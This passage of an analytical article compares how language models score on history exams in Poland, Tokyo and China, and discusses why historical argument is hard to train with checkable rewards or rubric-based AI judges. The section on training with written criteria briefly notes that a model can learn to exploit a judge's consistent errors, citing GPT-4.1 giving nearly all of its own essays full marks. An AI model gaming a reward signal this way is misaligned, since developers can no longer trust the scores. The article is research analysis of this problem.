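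### What do people say about essays by models?

The Polish exam is the best comparison with Tokyo because it has official marking guidelines and includes a long essay, which must be at least 600 words and is worth 15 of the 60 points. Each model wrote three essays on every topic from three years of exams. Trzoss and colleagues marked them by the guidelines, and an experienced examiner checked the marks.

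Every model except GPT-4o averaged well over 14 points. Human candidates averaged only 44% on the exam as a whole.

Some topics gave a thesis that candidates were supposed to reject or only partly accept. One such thesis was that wars with Turkey contributed most to Poland's decline in the 17th century. A good answer would weigh these wars against other causes, such as the Swedish invasion and the Cossack uprising. The table shows how four of the models handled such topics.

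| | Average for all essays (of 15) | Rejected the thesis | Partly agreed | Fully agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.9 | 11% | 22% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.9 | 44% | 22% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.8 | 78% | 11% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 13.5 | 67% | 11% | 22% |

GPT-5.4 was the worst of the eight models at this, although its essays earned nearly full marks. GPT-4o had the lowest marks but usually rejected the thesis. Essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68, and those that took the right side averaged 14.69.

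The sample is small, possibly only nine essays per model, judging by the percentages. Still, OpenAI's model did worse than Google's at judging causes, as in Tokyo, though this time the marks did not show it. Kawaijuku's instructors may have noticed a weakness that graders following the Polish guidelines would have missed.

The length rules could also explain some of the difference. A Polish essay has a minimum length, so a model can include every relevant fact and explain it. The line limit in the Tokyo exam prevents this.

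In *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, Hutchinson (2026) compared five earlier history tests and found that models did much worse when they had to write answers than when they chose from a list. He concluded that historical reasoning was beyond the leading models. The Polish marks seem to contradict that conclusion, but the models' tendency to agree with a false thesis gives it some support.

Historians who have read models' essays without grading them tend to praise their competence and complain that they lack depth. The Historical Association's *Using Large Learning Models in the History Classroom* described essays by early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard as "detailed and of reasonable quality". Third-year university students had each asked a model to write 500 words on a standard essay question, then written a 1,500-word critique of the result.

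In *A small experiment in academic writing*, Poy (2026) asked one of Google's cheapest models for 1,500 words on how historians have written about labour in pre-1930 Argentina, a subject he knows well. He found no glaring errors, but called the text imprecise, superficial, bland and often a bit misleading. He expected readers to recognise it as AI writing within seconds, but was less sure they would recognise a second text, also written entirely by AI.

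*AI's Personas and Historical Knowledge* (2026) describes the opposite fault, in which model narratives are coherent but depend on one false fact. A grader who looked mainly for connections might reward such an answer.

The complaint about the Tokyo exam answers also appears in these studies. Gao and colleagues put it most directly, writing that models reach conclusions without a complete chain of evidence or a correct timeline. None of the studies reports a mark as low as 25% on a school-level exam.

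### Why might historical argument be harder to train?

The usual explanation starts from the checkable answers that make mathematics easier to train. In simplified form, the training works like this:

1. The model writes several solutions, say eight, to a mathematics problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives it 1 point or 0.
3. If two solutions are right, the average is 0.25. The right ones are 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it.
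4. The developers adjust the model to make the text of the above-average solutions more likely and that of the others less likely.
5. After a huge number of problems, useful habits such as checking a step or trying another method become common.

劉's slides from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, *推論タスクに強いLLMの開発動向*, list a clear answer as a condition for this kind of training. They also include an example without one, the question of what contributed most to the fall of the Roman Empire. Three sample answers give different causes: a mixture of internal decay and invasion, an inflexible bureaucracy, and the spread of Christianity. A program has no correct answer to compare these with, so a person or another model has to choose among them.

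If developers instead used history questions with short answers, such as the year the last western Roman emperor lost his throne, they would mainly reward recall. A model could learn thousands of dates this way without getting better at explaining why the empire fell.

The Chinese test gives this explanation some support. If practice on checkable problems had made models much better at historical argument, thinking before answering should have helped them a lot. Thinking raised GPT-5.2's score from 11.1% to 14.1% but hardly changed Gemini's or DeepSeek-V3.2's. It may help more on difficult questions, where scores fell less for models that reasoned at length.

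According to the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), researchers have barely tested reasoning models on history, and most existing studies focus on knowledge.

The historian Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, advises choosing historical problems whose solutions can be clearly proved or disproved. He thinks reasoning models have done so well in mathematics in large part because its problems have such solutions.

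### Why checkable rewards can't be the whole explanation

Gemini is also a reasoning model, yet it did far better than ChatGPT on the Tokyo paper. In the Chinese test, two other reasoning models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, scored 28.1% and 26.9%, about twice GPT-5.2 Thinking's score. DeepSeek-R1 is an especially good counterexample because its developers relied heavily on checkable problems in mathematics and programming. But DeepSeek-R1 also judged the test and may have favoured answers like its own.

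OpenAI's models all did poorly on that test. The older reasoning model o3 scored 14.7%, and the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 10.8%. The cause may therefore be something specific to OpenAI's models, such as less Chinese text in their training or a habit of writing brief answers. Both would probably matter less on the Tokyo world history exam, because it is in Japanese and its graders complained that some of ChatGPT's answers were too long.

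### Training with written criteria

Developers can also reward answers that a program can't check. They write a list of criteria, have another model decide which ones an answer meets, and use the total as the reward.

The marking scheme for the North-South problem could be used in training. An answer with only vague connections would get 4 points and one that explained them would get 10, so training would make explanations more common. This works only if the judge can tell that a phrase like "against this background" doesn't explain how two events are connected.

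AI judges are moderately good at assessing history essays. The assessment company No More Marking worked with schools to have AI and teachers judge the same essays. Its *Updates from our AI assessment projects* reports that they agreed on 77% of decisions, compared with about 85% for ordinary writing. If the AI's decisions were used to train a model, and the teachers were always right, 77 of every 100 decisions would push the model in the right direction and 23 in the wrong one. Training would be slower than in mathematics, but it could still work.

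Consistent errors are a bigger problem, because a model can learn to exploit them. In an Estonian experiment that did not involve history, GPT-4.1 wrote 20 school-leaving essays and then gave 19 of them full marks, according to *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026). A model marked this generously has almost no room to raise its score. Of 764 student essays, one human grader gave full marks to seven and another to two.

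The criteria also matter. A model trained on the Polish guidelines would gain almost nothing from rejecting a false thesis, since doing so changed the score by a hundredth of a point.

Training of this kind has improved long writing, at least as scored by AI judges. In 2025 Ant Group, the Chinese company involved in the imperial examination test, trained a model with written criteria on about 5,000 examples. Its average on a set of open-ended tests rose by about 5 percentage points, with the clearest gains in the humanities. The same year, researchers in China and Singapore used separate rewards for length, quality and structure to train LongWriter-Zero, which scored higher than the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on two tests of long writing. Neither project had examiners mark history essays.

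*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could represent the English-speaking world of 1831 to 1930. Models were worse at writing a convincing answer than at choosing the best one, and reasoning models could usually tell when their own answer was weak. If the same is true of exam essays, ChatGPT could have improved its answers by criticising and rewriting its drafts. But exam essays require explaining historical events, which is a different skill from sounding like someone of the period.

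### What newer models can do

In January 2025 Breen found a model's ideas about history well-informed but predictable. He has described language models as "exquisitely well-tuned machines for finding the median viewpoint". By September 2026, after trying GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on alchemical texts and 17th-century letters, he expected historians working with such models to make numerous advances. He wrote that this had not been true a year earlier.

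Two months later, the historian Humphries (2026) reported in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* that OpenAI's newest model could research an open historical problem from start to finish and form its own hypotheses. That requires connecting pieces of evidence, a skill that Kawaijuku's instructors had found weak in GPT-5.2 Thinking.

A model doing this kind of research has advantages that it didn't have in the Tokyo test. It can look up sources, discard a hypothesis that doesn't fit, and use as much space as it needs. None of these historians had the newer models write 600-character essays for an examiner to mark.
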